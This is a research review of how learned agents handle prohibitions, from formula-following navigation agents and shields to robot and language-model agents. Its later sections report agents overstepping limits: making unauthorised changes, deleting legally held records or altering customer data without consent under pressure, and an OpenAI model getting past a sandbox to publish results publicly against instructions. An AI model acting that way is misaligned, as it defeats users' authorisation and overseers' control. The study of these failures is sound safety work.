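Suppose a robot must reach blue, and each time it does, it must then reach magenta without touching green. A ring of green zones surrounds the nearest blue zone, and another blue zone is further away, in the open. Green is allowed until the robot reaches blue, so it drives through the ring to the nearer zone. Once it arrives, green is forbidden, and every way out crosses the ring.

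The constraint doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the avoid set of the current subgoal. Once inside the ring, the robot can satisfy its new constraint by staying where it is, so the likely result is a timeout. A violation is more likely if the robot enters blue at full speed with a green zone just beyond. Green becomes forbidden only when the robot touches blue, which may be too late to brake.

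Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy choice can miss an existing solution. They suggest trying other sequences of subgoals if the agent can restart in the same environment. This wouldn't help a robot that gets only one attempt.

GenZ-LTL has a remedy for impossible subgoals. If the agent hasn't reached its subgoal within a time limit, it marks the subgoal as unreachable and tries another. The limit is the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training, plus a margin. In one test, the task was ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), on maps where blue and green never overlapped but were closer than magenta. The other agents tended to get stuck looking for the overlap, while GenZ-LTL gave up on it and went to magenta. Both options have the same avoid set, so the agent can spend time on the impossible one without violating the formula as long as it stays out of yellow. The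 remedy doesn't help in the green ring, where the agent has no other subgoal to try.

Guo and colleagues defend looking only one stage ahead. A policy that receives whole sequences can fail on sequences longer than those in training, and a robot often can't see its later goals anyway. When they hid half of the map from both agents, GenZ-LTL still succeeded more often than DeepLTL and violated constraints less often. That comparison has the same confounds as the ablation, so it doesn't show that looking ahead is useless. Jackermeier and Abate designed DeepLTL to look ahead because a short-sighted agent can take needlessly long routes.

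Work from 2026 has mostly gone back to giving the agent more information about the task. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* adds an attention mechanism that lets the policy consider future subgoals. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) instead give the policy a summary of the current automaton node, using a translation method that labels every node with detailed task information. A policy using either design could in principle learn to stay out of the green ring, though neither paper's main claims concern violations.

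*SpecMAGIC* (2026), which extends the approach to teams of agents, uses a separate planner to look ahead. The planner searches over reach-avoid subtasks and is probabilistically complete, which means that if a valid plan exists, the chance of finding it approaches 1 as the search continues. This guarantee doesn't cover the learned policies that carry out the plan. For those policies, *SpecMAGIC* lists other safe reinforcement learning methods as future work because they may handle safety constraints better.

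## Can avoidance be enforced or composed instead of learned?

An agent can keep out of forbidden zones without learning what "not" means, but someone has to supply information that a learning agent picks up by trial and error. A program can compute the value of a negated task by arithmetic, refuse to reuse any skill that might break the new formula, or block forbidden moves when the agent attempts them. In small worlds with predictable moves, refusing skills and blocking moves have both reduced violations to zero. The guarantees hold only if the supplied information is right, and the agent sometimes has to give up on its task.

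### Computing "not" by arithmetic

Negating an ordinary value function doesn't work, because the function gives only the value of the best goal from each state. If the best goal is yellow, with a value of 1.9, that number contains no information about how to reach blue.

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with an *extended* value function Q(s, g, a), the total reward for taking action a in state s and then heading for goal g. The agent learns a value for every goal, including goals that the current task doesn't reward. Let Q_max belong to a task in which every goal pays the high reward, and Q_min to one in which every goal pays the low reward. Then:

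not A: Q_max + Q_min − Q_A

A or B: the larger of Q_A and Q_B

A and B: the smaller of Q_A and Q_B

An agent is in a corridor with a yellow zone one square to its right, a blue zone two squares to its right and a green zone four squares to its left. As in one of the paper's experiments, each move gives a reward of −0.1 and stopping in a wanted zone gives 2. We assume stopping in an unwanted zone gives 0. The table shows the value of heading for each zone from the starting square.

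| Zone | Moves | Every zone wanted | No zone wanted | "Yellow" | "Not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| blue | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| green | 4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

For blue, the last column is 1.8 + (−0.2) − (−0.2) = 1.8, the highest value in the column. The agent therefore goes to blue, even though it may never have trained on a task with negation.

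Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the result is exact under certain conditions. All tasks must share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and their rewards may differ only at the goals. The agent must also have learned the optimal values for the tasks it combines. In experiments that broke some of these conditions, for example with random transitions, the composed policies were still optimal or very close to it.

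In a grid of four rooms, an agent that had learned only "visit a top room" and "visit a left room" could carry out all 16 logical combinations of the two tasks. One combination, "neither top nor left", sent it to the bottom-right room, which neither training task had rewarded. Networks were often unreliable in similar tests, which used held-out words in negated goals.

The table also shows that the "not yellow" column can be built by copying the "every zone wanted" column for blue and green and the "no zone wanted" column for yellow. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always works in deterministic environments, so two learned value functions are enough for any number of goals. Negating a task then means swapping its lists of wanted and unwanted goals.

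They also give a counterexample for environments with random transitions. If a route to blue sometimes ends in green, the value of taking it depends on whether green is also acceptable. In the worst case, every set of acceptable goals therefore needs its own policy, which means 1,024 policies for ten goals.

### A negated goal does not clear the route

In the corridor, the agent told "not yellow" walks through yellow to reach blue. A zone counts as reached only if the agent chooses to stop there, so crossing yellow carries no more penalty than crossing a blank square. As with the negated goals that León and colleagues tested, "not yellow" restricts only the agent's destination, not its route.

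If entering any zone ended the episode, the agent would instead turn left and go to green, because the extended reward includes a very large penalty for ending in the wrong zone. But it would also avoid every zone except its target, including the harmless ones.

In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) extend the algebra to temporal formulas and address this problem. They note that a robot with separate skills for reaching a button, a cylinder and a blue region will drive through the blue region whenever it lies on the way to the button. To prevent this, they give the agent a memory of which propositions have changed since the current stage of the task began, and they call the tracked propositions *constraints*.

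When yellow is a constraint, reaching blue after crossing yellow and reaching blue without crossing it are two different goals. The avoid clause becomes a negated goal, "finish in blue and not have touched yellow", which the same arithmetic can handle. If the task in the corridor were to reach blue or green without touching yellow, the agent would now go to green.

A *skill machine* is an automaton that specifies which composed skill to use at each node. To build one, a planner first calculates a value for every arrow in the formula's automaton. The agent aims for the arrow with the highest value and tries to avoid every arrow with a value of zero. For ¬yellow U blue, the arrow to *done* has the highest value and the arrow to *failed* has a value of zero, which gives the usual instruction to reach blue and avoid yellow. A breach that the agent can recover from has a positive value, so the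 agent doesn't treat it as forbidden.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting agent always satisfies the formula if transitions are deterministic and the agent can achieve the condition on every arrow from every state. "Achieve" must mean "achieve without breaking a constraint" here. Otherwise the corridor, where the agent can reach blue only through yellow, would be a counterexample.

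The assumption can also fail in ordinary ways. In one test, the agent had to visit an office, but not before fetching coffee, in a building where it could never leave one of the coffee squares. Without further training, it failed completely, because the planner picked the arrow that would finish the task in one step. That arrow required a square with both coffee and an office, and none existed. After extra training on this task, the agent learned the best policy.

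The designer also has to decide before training what a user might later forbid. The office world had ten propositions but only one constraint, which covered breakable decorations, so the agent could not have obeyed a new rule against entering room A. Making all ten propositions constraints would raise the number of possible goals from 2¹¹ (2,048) to 2²⁰ (about a million), though many could never occur. In a video game with five propositions, the researchers made all five constraints. The composed policies came close to the best possible score on average, with occasional failures on the hardest tasks because the learned skills were imperfect. The results are average rewards, so they don't show how many of those failures were violations.

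### Reusing only skills with a compatible record

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) leaves the learned skills unchanged and restricts when the agent may use them. The agent first learns policies for a set of training formulas. A program then splits these policies into skills and records what stays true while each skill runs and what is true when it finishes. The program also runs each skill from every square of the map to estimate how often it finishes as intended.

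For the new formula ¬yellow U blue, the agent needs a skill that stays out of yellow until it reaches blue. It can use a skill from the training formula ¬(yellow ∨ green) U blue, which avoids green as well as yellow, but not one from F blue, whose record permits yellow along the way.

The paper tests two matching rules. The *constrained* rule accepts a skill only if the new formula requires everything the skill's record permits at that stage. The *relaxed* rule accepts a partial match, as long as nothing in the record could ruin the task. Both rules reject the F blue skill here.

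This check can reject skills that would have been safe. The F blue skill might never go near yellow on a particular map, but its record doesn't include the route. Since the program already runs every skill from every square, it could store the zones each run passed through and recover some of these skills.

The abstract reports that the agent satisfied over 90% of 500 unseen formulas after training on 50 and never violated a safety constraint. Both figures are accurate, but most of the formulas could not have been violated. The 500 formulas consist of five sets of 100:

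- *Hard* orders, such as ¬b U a, forbid *b* until the agent has reached *a*.
- *Soft* orders, such as F (a ∧ F b), only require another visit to *b* after *a*.
- *Strictly soft* orders also require that the visit to *b* come at a later step than *a*.
- *No orders* formulas are plain lists of things to visit.
- *Mixed* formulas combine the three kinds of order.

Only the hard and mixed sets contain formulas that the agent can permanently violate, so the record of no violations comes from at most 200 formulas, each tested on four maps of 19 × 19 squares. The agent was nearly perfect on the other 300 formulas. If it had satisfied all of those, it would have needed a success rate of just over 75% on the hard and mixed formulas to reach the reported overall success rate.

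Liu and colleagues also trained a version of LTL2Action on the same 50 formulas instead of its usual stream of new ones, and it broke formulas about as often as an agent that moved at random. The comparison shows that LTL-Transfer needs far fewer training formulas, but it is weak evidence about how well LTL2Action handles prohibitions after its usual training.

When no suitable skill exists, LTL-Transfer stops. Under the constrained rule, most failures occurred before the agent moved, because no chain of permitted skills completed the task. Under the relaxed rule, the agent more often started the task, tried all its safe skills and stopped partway.

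In a demonstration of this, Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, had learned to fetch a book without first visiting desk A and to fetch juice without first visiting desk B. It completed new delivery tasks that used these skills in other combinations. It aborted another task, which required it to fetch the book while avoiding the juice and both desks, because its book skill was only known to avoid desk A.

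A user who cares more about the prohibition than the delivery would want this behaviour, but it requires that stopping be safe. A car on a motorway, unlike a robot in a lab, can't safely stop. The method also depends on correct labels and on moves that work the same way every time, since a skill that moves differently than it did in testing can enter a zone it was recorded as avoiding. The program tests the skills on one map, so they transfer to new formulas but not to new layouts, unlike the agents tested in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv.

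### Blocking the move before it happens

A *shield* is a separate component that checks the agent's actions and stops any that would lead to a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the formula and a simplified model of the world.

Suppose that a robot with the task ¬yellow U blue is driving straight at a yellow zone, with no blue in between. At each step it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. It then moves forward by its new speed, which can be 0 to 3 squares. A program would build the shield as follows:

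1. It takes the safety part of the formula, "no yellow before blue". In the automaton, *waiting* and *done* are safe and *failed* is not.
2. It takes a model of how the robot moves. Here the model needs only the distance to yellow and the speed.
3. It combines the two into a game. The environment chooses what the robot observes, the robot chooses an action, and the robot loses if it ever reaches *failed*.
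4. It removes every state in which the robot can't be sure of staying safe. At distance 1 with speed 2 or 3, and at distance 2 with speed 3, even braking carries the robot into yellow, so these states go first. At distance 3 with speed 3, braking leads to distance 1 with speed 2, which is already gone, so this state goes too. The remaining states form the *winning region*.
5. While the robot is running, the shield allows only actions that keep it in the winning region.

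At distance 5 with speed 2, for example, the shield blocks acceleration, which would take the robot to distance 2 with speed 3. The robot may still hold its speed or brake. Once the robot reaches blue, the automaton moves to *done* and the shield permits every action. For F blue ∧ G ¬yellow, the shield would stay active after blue.

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. In both cases, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the safety part of the formula, even during training, provided that the model covers everything the world can do. The guarantee doesn't weaken in longer episodes, whereas a learned policy gets worse at obeying global clauses. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if taking it could make a violation unavoidable in some world consistent with the model.

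Their experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game *Seaquest* and a water tank, and all reported times for computing a shield were two seconds or less. The water-tank shield has to plan ahead because an open valve must stay open for at least three seconds, while up to 2 litres flow in per second. It therefore refuses to open the valve once the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres. In the driving test, the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the shielded agent's top score.

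### What a shield can cost

None of these experiments showed a loss in performance, but the method can be very restrictive. Suppose the robot's brakes occasionally fail for one step. The model must include this failure even if it happens only once in a million steps, and the game is solved for the worst case, in which the brakes fail at every step. The robot is then unsafe whenever it is moving, however far away the yellow zone is, so the shield prevents it from driving towards the zone at all.

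The shield also doesn't make the agent reach blue. If the policy keeps steering into yellow, the shield turns a violation into a timeout unless the replacement action happens to put the agent on a path to blue.

On φ8 in LetterWorld, LTL2Action succeeds in 20% of episodes and violates the formula in 47%. A shield would leave the successful episodes unchanged and remove all the violations. The success rate would then be between 20% and 67%, depending on how often the agent found another route in episodes where the shield blocked it.

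A perfect safety record with a shield is not evidence that the agent has learned to avoid anything. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can penalise the agent for its original choice or give it the reward for the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for the replacement never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and that even the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

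### A rule checker for robots that use language models

*Plug in the Safety Chip* applies the same idea to robots whose actions come from a language model. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) compares three agents, all based on a 2023 version of GPT-4 that proposes one action at a time:

- The base agent receives the task but not the safety rules.
- The second agent receives the rules in its prompt, in ordinary English, and has to reason about them itself.
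- The third agent has the safety chip, a module that tracks the robot's state against rules in LTL. The module rejects unsafe actions and sends the agent an error message about the violation, and the agent then proposes something else.

The base agent serves as a no-prohibition control, which the navigation experiments lacked. Comparing the second agent with the third measures what enforcement adds.

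The error message improves on a shield that silently substitutes an action, because the language model can use the message to plan a different route to the goal. But the module can enforce only what is in the formula. If someone mistranslates "don't enter the kitchen until the floor is dry", the robot will follow the wrong rule just as strictly. The module also needs information about the robot's state and the effect of each action, which is easier to provide for household actions such as "open the fridge" than for steering, where momentum matters.

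### What if nobody has a model?

The strongest argument for learned avoidance is that people use reinforcement learning mainly where they lack a good model. Nobody can easily write a small, reliable model of a four-legged robot on loose gravel or of pedestrians at a crossing. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of shielding, but they argue that this need is unavoidable because there is no way to know which actions are unsafe without a model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that many designers write the safety-relevant dynamics by hand and then treat them as complete.

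The original kind of shield can stop working if its model is incomplete. If the world does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. A robot whose model doesn't include ice could lose its protection the first time it skids. A learned policy such as GenZ-LTL's has no guarantee, but it would at least continue to respond to the forbidden zone in its sensor readings.

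However, this argument is weaker for the agents discussed so far. They all already rely on an error-free labelling function, so a shield would only need a model of movement in addition. That model is trivial in LetterWorld, and in ZoneEnv the lidar readings and a cautious estimate of the robot's stopping distance might be enough. These agents also train in simulators, which are themselves models, although it can be difficult to turn a simulator into a small model that covers every possible outcome. The four-legged robot is a better example of where learning may be the only practical option.

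The two approaches can also work together, with a learned policy choosing the route and a shield stopping the worst mistakes. Several papers from 2025 propose ways to make shields less dependent on a fixed model or rule.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and Platzer, 2025) lets an expert write a shield that depends on what the agent currently knows. In the braking example, the unknown could be the strength of the brakes. The shield would at first allow only speeds that are safe with weak brakes, then allow higher speeds as measurements narrowed the range of possible strengths. The safety proof covers the whole process, but the guarantee is probabilistic because the agent learns from noisy data.

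*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that repairs a specification when its assumptions turn out to be wrong, then builds a new shield from it. In *Seaquest* and a mine-pump control problem, agents with these shields kept following the rules and earned nearly the best possible reward as the environment changed.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to a class of specifications that includes every LTL formula, so a shield can also enforce requirements such as "keep visiting blue". A shield for the whole formula would have to keep the robot out of the ring of green zones where it gets trapped, whereas a shield that covers only safety would let it in, because standing still inside the ring breaks no safety rule.

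*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) is the most relevant work for agents that receive a new formula in every episode. It adapts a shield while the robot is running instead of recomputing it. Recomputing would be fast enough in a small world, since the shields for the grid worlds took at most two seconds to compute. Adaptation becomes useful when the model is large or the rule changes while the robot is moving. The designer still must specify the family of possible rules in advance, much as the designer of a skill machine must choose its constraints before training.

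## What do these failures say about other learned agents told not to do something?

Larger learned agents also break prohibitions while completing their tasks, and their success rates don't show these violations either. There is much less evidence that they break prohibitions for the same reasons as an agent in ZoneEnv. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language often fail when an instruction excludes something. Language-model agents obey most explicit prohibitions, but they break more when a request is ambiguous or when the rule prevents them from finishing the task.

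### What would establish the pattern?

The claim is that an agent's ability to reach the goal carries over to new instructions better than its obedience to the prohibition does. Testing this requires measuring the success rate and the violation rate on both familiar and new instructions. An agent that breaks its avoid clause in 12% of episodes on both kinds of formula has a problem with avoidance, but not with transfer. Comparisons of formula-following agents mostly give violation rates only for test formulas, so they don't show which problem an agent has.

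The clearest support comes from Hill and colleagues' simulated room, where lifting carried over to new objects much better than "not" did, though that experiment used negated goals rather than avoid clauses. The evidence for avoid clauses is mixed. LTL2Action did badly on long chains of them in one laboratory's tests and almost perfectly in another's, and GenZ-LTL rarely broke any finite formula. The pattern therefore holds for some agents with some kinds of training, but not for formula-following agents in general.

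### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a related failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The training reward was correct, but going right earned as much of it as seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

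The CoinRun agent kept avoiding obstacles but lost its goal, which is almost the reverse of dropping an avoid clause. A likely reason is that obstacles could kill the agent in any training level, but no training level tested whether it was pursuing the coin. If so, which behaviors carry over depends on what training tested, and prohibitions are not especially likely to fail.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Under this definition, a robot that clips a yellow area because it corners too fast has a capability failure. If the robot can drive around the area but ignores the avoid clause in an unfamiliar formula, that would count as goal misgeneralization.

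One of Shah and colleagues' agents was too cautious. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been gathering apples. Their closest example to a dropped prohibition is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. It was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but they describe the goal it displayed as being informative even when that was harmful.

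Later work has made the conditions more precise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training that stops once a policy's average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. It proves that if pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward in no more than a fraction ε of the training layouts, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still meets this stopping condition.

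The same reasoning applies to ¬a U b in LetterWorld, with "go to *b*" as the wrong goal. By the earlier estimate, an agent that ignores *a* breaks the clause in about 7% of episodes, so its average return is at most about 0.07 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.07 of the optimum could therefore produce an agent that ignores the clause, though the result shows only that this is possible.

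Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the layouts where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. For an agent that ignores *a*, those are layouts with *a* in the way. In their grid worlds, such methods were more robust than training on random layouts, though they didn't always prevent the failure. The formula-following agents discussed here train on random layouts.

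The order of training also matters. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. It tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents also learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. This gives some reason to worry about DeepLTL's ZoneEnv curriculum, which teaches the robot to reach colours before it teaches avoidance. But the maze agents received no instructions and had nothing to avoid, so these results don't show that the curriculum causes violations.

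A language model can also keep an ability and stop using it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model that answered multiple-choice questions in one of two personas, each of which refused questions carrying one of two labels. Reinforcement learning on questions with the first label raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with the second label fell from 0.40 to zero. The researchers designed the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

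### "Not" in pictures and robot instructions

Models that combine images and text had serious trouble with negation in early 2025. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested them on 79,000 examples, including tasks where they had to choose the right caption and some captions contained a negation. The models often did no better than chance. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) negated existing questions about images to make 7,379 two-choice questions, and 20 models did substantially worse on these than on the originals. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. These experiments tested whether models understand negation, not whether they avoid what they are told to avoid, and newer models may do better.

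The problem matters more when such a model controls a robot. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared matched instructions with and without negation in ten simulated scenarios. The negated instructions had the form "place any food except the chips on the plate". The table gives success rates in per cent for three such models.

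| Model | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions | Negated instructions, after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09 | 1.05 | 68.85 |
| π0 | 68.20 | 15.40 | 71.25 |
| π0.5 | 92.77 | 2.60 | 88.60 |

The first two columns describe models fine-tuned only on affirmative instructions. On a physical robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 91.6% of trials with affirmative instructions and 12.4% of trials with negated ones.

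A score of 2.60% is too low to come from random choice. If the robot can pick chips, fries or a hamburger, a random pick satisfies "except the chips" two times in three. The robot probably picks the object the instruction names, as the agent in the simulated room tended to do with the racket. The score doesn't confirm this, because an episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion. Dropping the hamburger is therefore scored the same as picking the chips.

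Training on negated instructions clearly helps, but Li and colleagues aimed to adapt each model to a given set of them. The last column therefore doesn't show that a robot would respect an exclusion it had not been trained on. In addition, most of their examples are negated goals rather than avoid clauses.

Having a second model look at the scene and rewrite each negated instruction as a positive command raised π0.5's success on negated instructions to 55.70% but lowered its success on affirmative ones to 71.58%. GenZ-LTL gets much the same translation from its automaton without mistakes, because its formula and labels are exact.

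A robot can do the wrong thing even when its network has encoded the instruction correctly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robot policies to pick up a different visible object from the one that usually went with the scene. The policies mostly picked up the usual object, yet a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, could accurately recover which object the instruction had named.

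Those instructions contained no prohibitions, but the method would work for avoid clauses. LTL2Action's encoder compresses the whole formula into 32 numbers. If a probe could recover the forbidden colour from those numbers in episodes where the agent entered it anyway, the encoder would not be the cause of the failure.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that robots often started moving when their instruction was empty or meaningless. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop the robot in any of the six models tested.

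*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores safety separately from success, using rules written in a relative of LTL for continuous signals. The rules cover problems such as excessive contact and disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes on average, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. The benchmark applies the rules only to recorded behaviour, and the robots were not told to follow them. The results therefore show how often unsafe behaviour can occur despite a high success rate, but they don't measure how well robots obey prohibitions.

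### Language-model agents with a goal and a prohibition

Language models do respond to the word "not". *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested them with a control that the navigation studies lack, in which the model isn't told what to avoid. The models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Google's gemma-3-4b avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of descriptions when it wasn't told what they were, and in 91.2% when its prompt listed them. With the list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided them in 97.4% of descriptions, but in only 72.2% when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

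Some agents do even better in ordinary work. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes 840 runs in which two versions of GPT-5.6 did office tasks under rules that forbade one tool. Neither version used it. If the runs were independent, the true rate of using the tool would very probably be below 0.4%, but they aren't fully independent because they repeat the same few tasks.

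*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) suggests that agents break prohibitions less often than they miss goals, contrary to what the original claim implies. It tests agents on customer-management software and checks separately for forbidden actions and for changes to protected records. Of 2,640 runs on tasks with such checks, 91.2% passed all of them, but only 66.8% met every requirement of the task. So 232 runs broke a prohibition, and another 644 failed for other reasons. Violations made up about a quarter of the failures, compared with just over half for LTL2Action on φ15. Some of the agents may have avoided violations by getting little done.

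*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often models break a weaker kind of prohibition, the one against doing more than the user authorised. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each handled 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. A program compared every change they made with a list of permitted changes. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal at nearly the same rate, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

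Ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit the description, made up only 45 of the 201 tasks but about 57% of the runs with an unauthorised change. The models had instructions to ask instead of guessing, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorised change.

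### When the rule stands in the way

Violations become more frequent when obeying the rule means leaving the task unfinished. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a database below a size limit, and the only way to do so was to delete records under a legal hold. In every task, the agent could instead stop and report the problem.

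The researchers ran each task with and without added pressure to persist, in the form of a line telling the agent to see the task through and a reminder whenever it tried to stop early. The pressure raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The one commercial model among the four went from no violations to 27.1%. When a simulated user kept asking the agent to justify its last action, the rate for the other three models fell from 68.8% to 41.7%, close to their rate without the pressure.

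Because finishing always required a violation, the experiment can't show whether an agent would choose a safe route if there were one. The setup resembles a ZoneEnv layout in which yellow surrounds blue. The reward trade-off described earlier doesn't explain the result, since a guaranteed violation is never worthwhile under the usual ±1 reward. The agents were also weighing a user's request against a rule in a separate document, whereas a formula contains both the goal and the prohibition.

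Pressure can also come from a customer. *Concordat* (2026) tests whether agents follow a rule to get an explicit yes before changing a customer's records. With cooperative customers, an agent based on Anthropic's Haiku model always complied. Under pressure, it broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. A modified agent that couldn't access the tools for making changes until the customer agreed never broke the rule.

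The modified Haiku agent also passed seven fewer runs than the standard agent on the benchmark's own success score. Of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, 11 were violations that the benchmark counted as successes. In those 11, the standard agent made the change without permission, while the modified agent kept refusing and finally transferred the customer to a human.

Models vary widely in how often they violate constraints. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets, and their violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%. Most were at or above 25%.

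### A documented case at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model's task was to improve results on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but it published them in the benchmark's public GitHub repository, despite a sandbox meant to block outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method.

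The benchmark's own instructions include submitting results on GitHub, so the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. This makes the case more complicated than an ignored prohibition. A formula-following agent never faces this choice, because its formula is its only instruction.

According to OpenAI, earlier models didn't find a way out of the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. They might have published too if they had found one, so a record without violations can mislead.

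### Which lessons carry over?

In both the small and large systems, finishing the task produces a visible result, but a prohibition has a visible effect only if the agent breaks it. Many evaluations of both record only whether the agent finished, so neither developers nor users learn what it did on the way.

The differences are large, though. Formulas and labels are exact in the small experiments, but a person who says "don't touch the production database" may not have said whether reading from it counts. Ambiguous requests led to most of the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, and ZoneEnv has nothing equivalent to them.

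Formula-following agents are also tiny networks that start with no knowledge of language. Pretraining on text gives a language model a usable understanding of "not" before it is trained to act, but it also gives the model default behaviors. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models writing code followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their usual style, and compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that conflicted with it. The study suggests that "do not use Y" may be harder to follow than "use X" because the model has to suppress a default. An LTL2Action agent starts training without such defaults, but it can develop some during training.

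The table sets out how far each lesson from the small agents has support in larger ones.

| Lesson from formula-following agents | Evidence in larger systems |
|---|---|
| Success rates hide violations | Tested and confirmed in robots (*SafeVLA-Bench*) and language-model agents (*Task Success Is Not Enough*, *Concordat*) |
| Agents need practice with "not", and positive instructions alone don't provide it | Tested in robots, mainly for negated goals (Li and colleagues) |
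| Blocking a forbidden action is more reliable than telling the agent to avoid it | Tested in a few small studies, including *Concordat* and the LTL safety module for household robots |
| Violations accumulate over long episodes | Suggestive, from one developer's account without rates (OpenAI) |
| Training that rarely puts the forbidden thing in the way can leave an agent indifferent to it | Hypothesis, with a theorem and grid-world experiments on a related failure (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |
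| A constraint works better than a fixed penalty | Hypothesis; none of the larger studies here compares them |

Even where the same lesson holds, the cause may differ. In a long ZoneEnv episode, DeepLTL receives its avoid set at every step, so it can't forget the prohibition. Violations accumulate because it keeps driving past forbidden zones. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. That training would not help DeepLTL, and improving a robot's steering would not show how to fix a model that has lost track of what its user told it.
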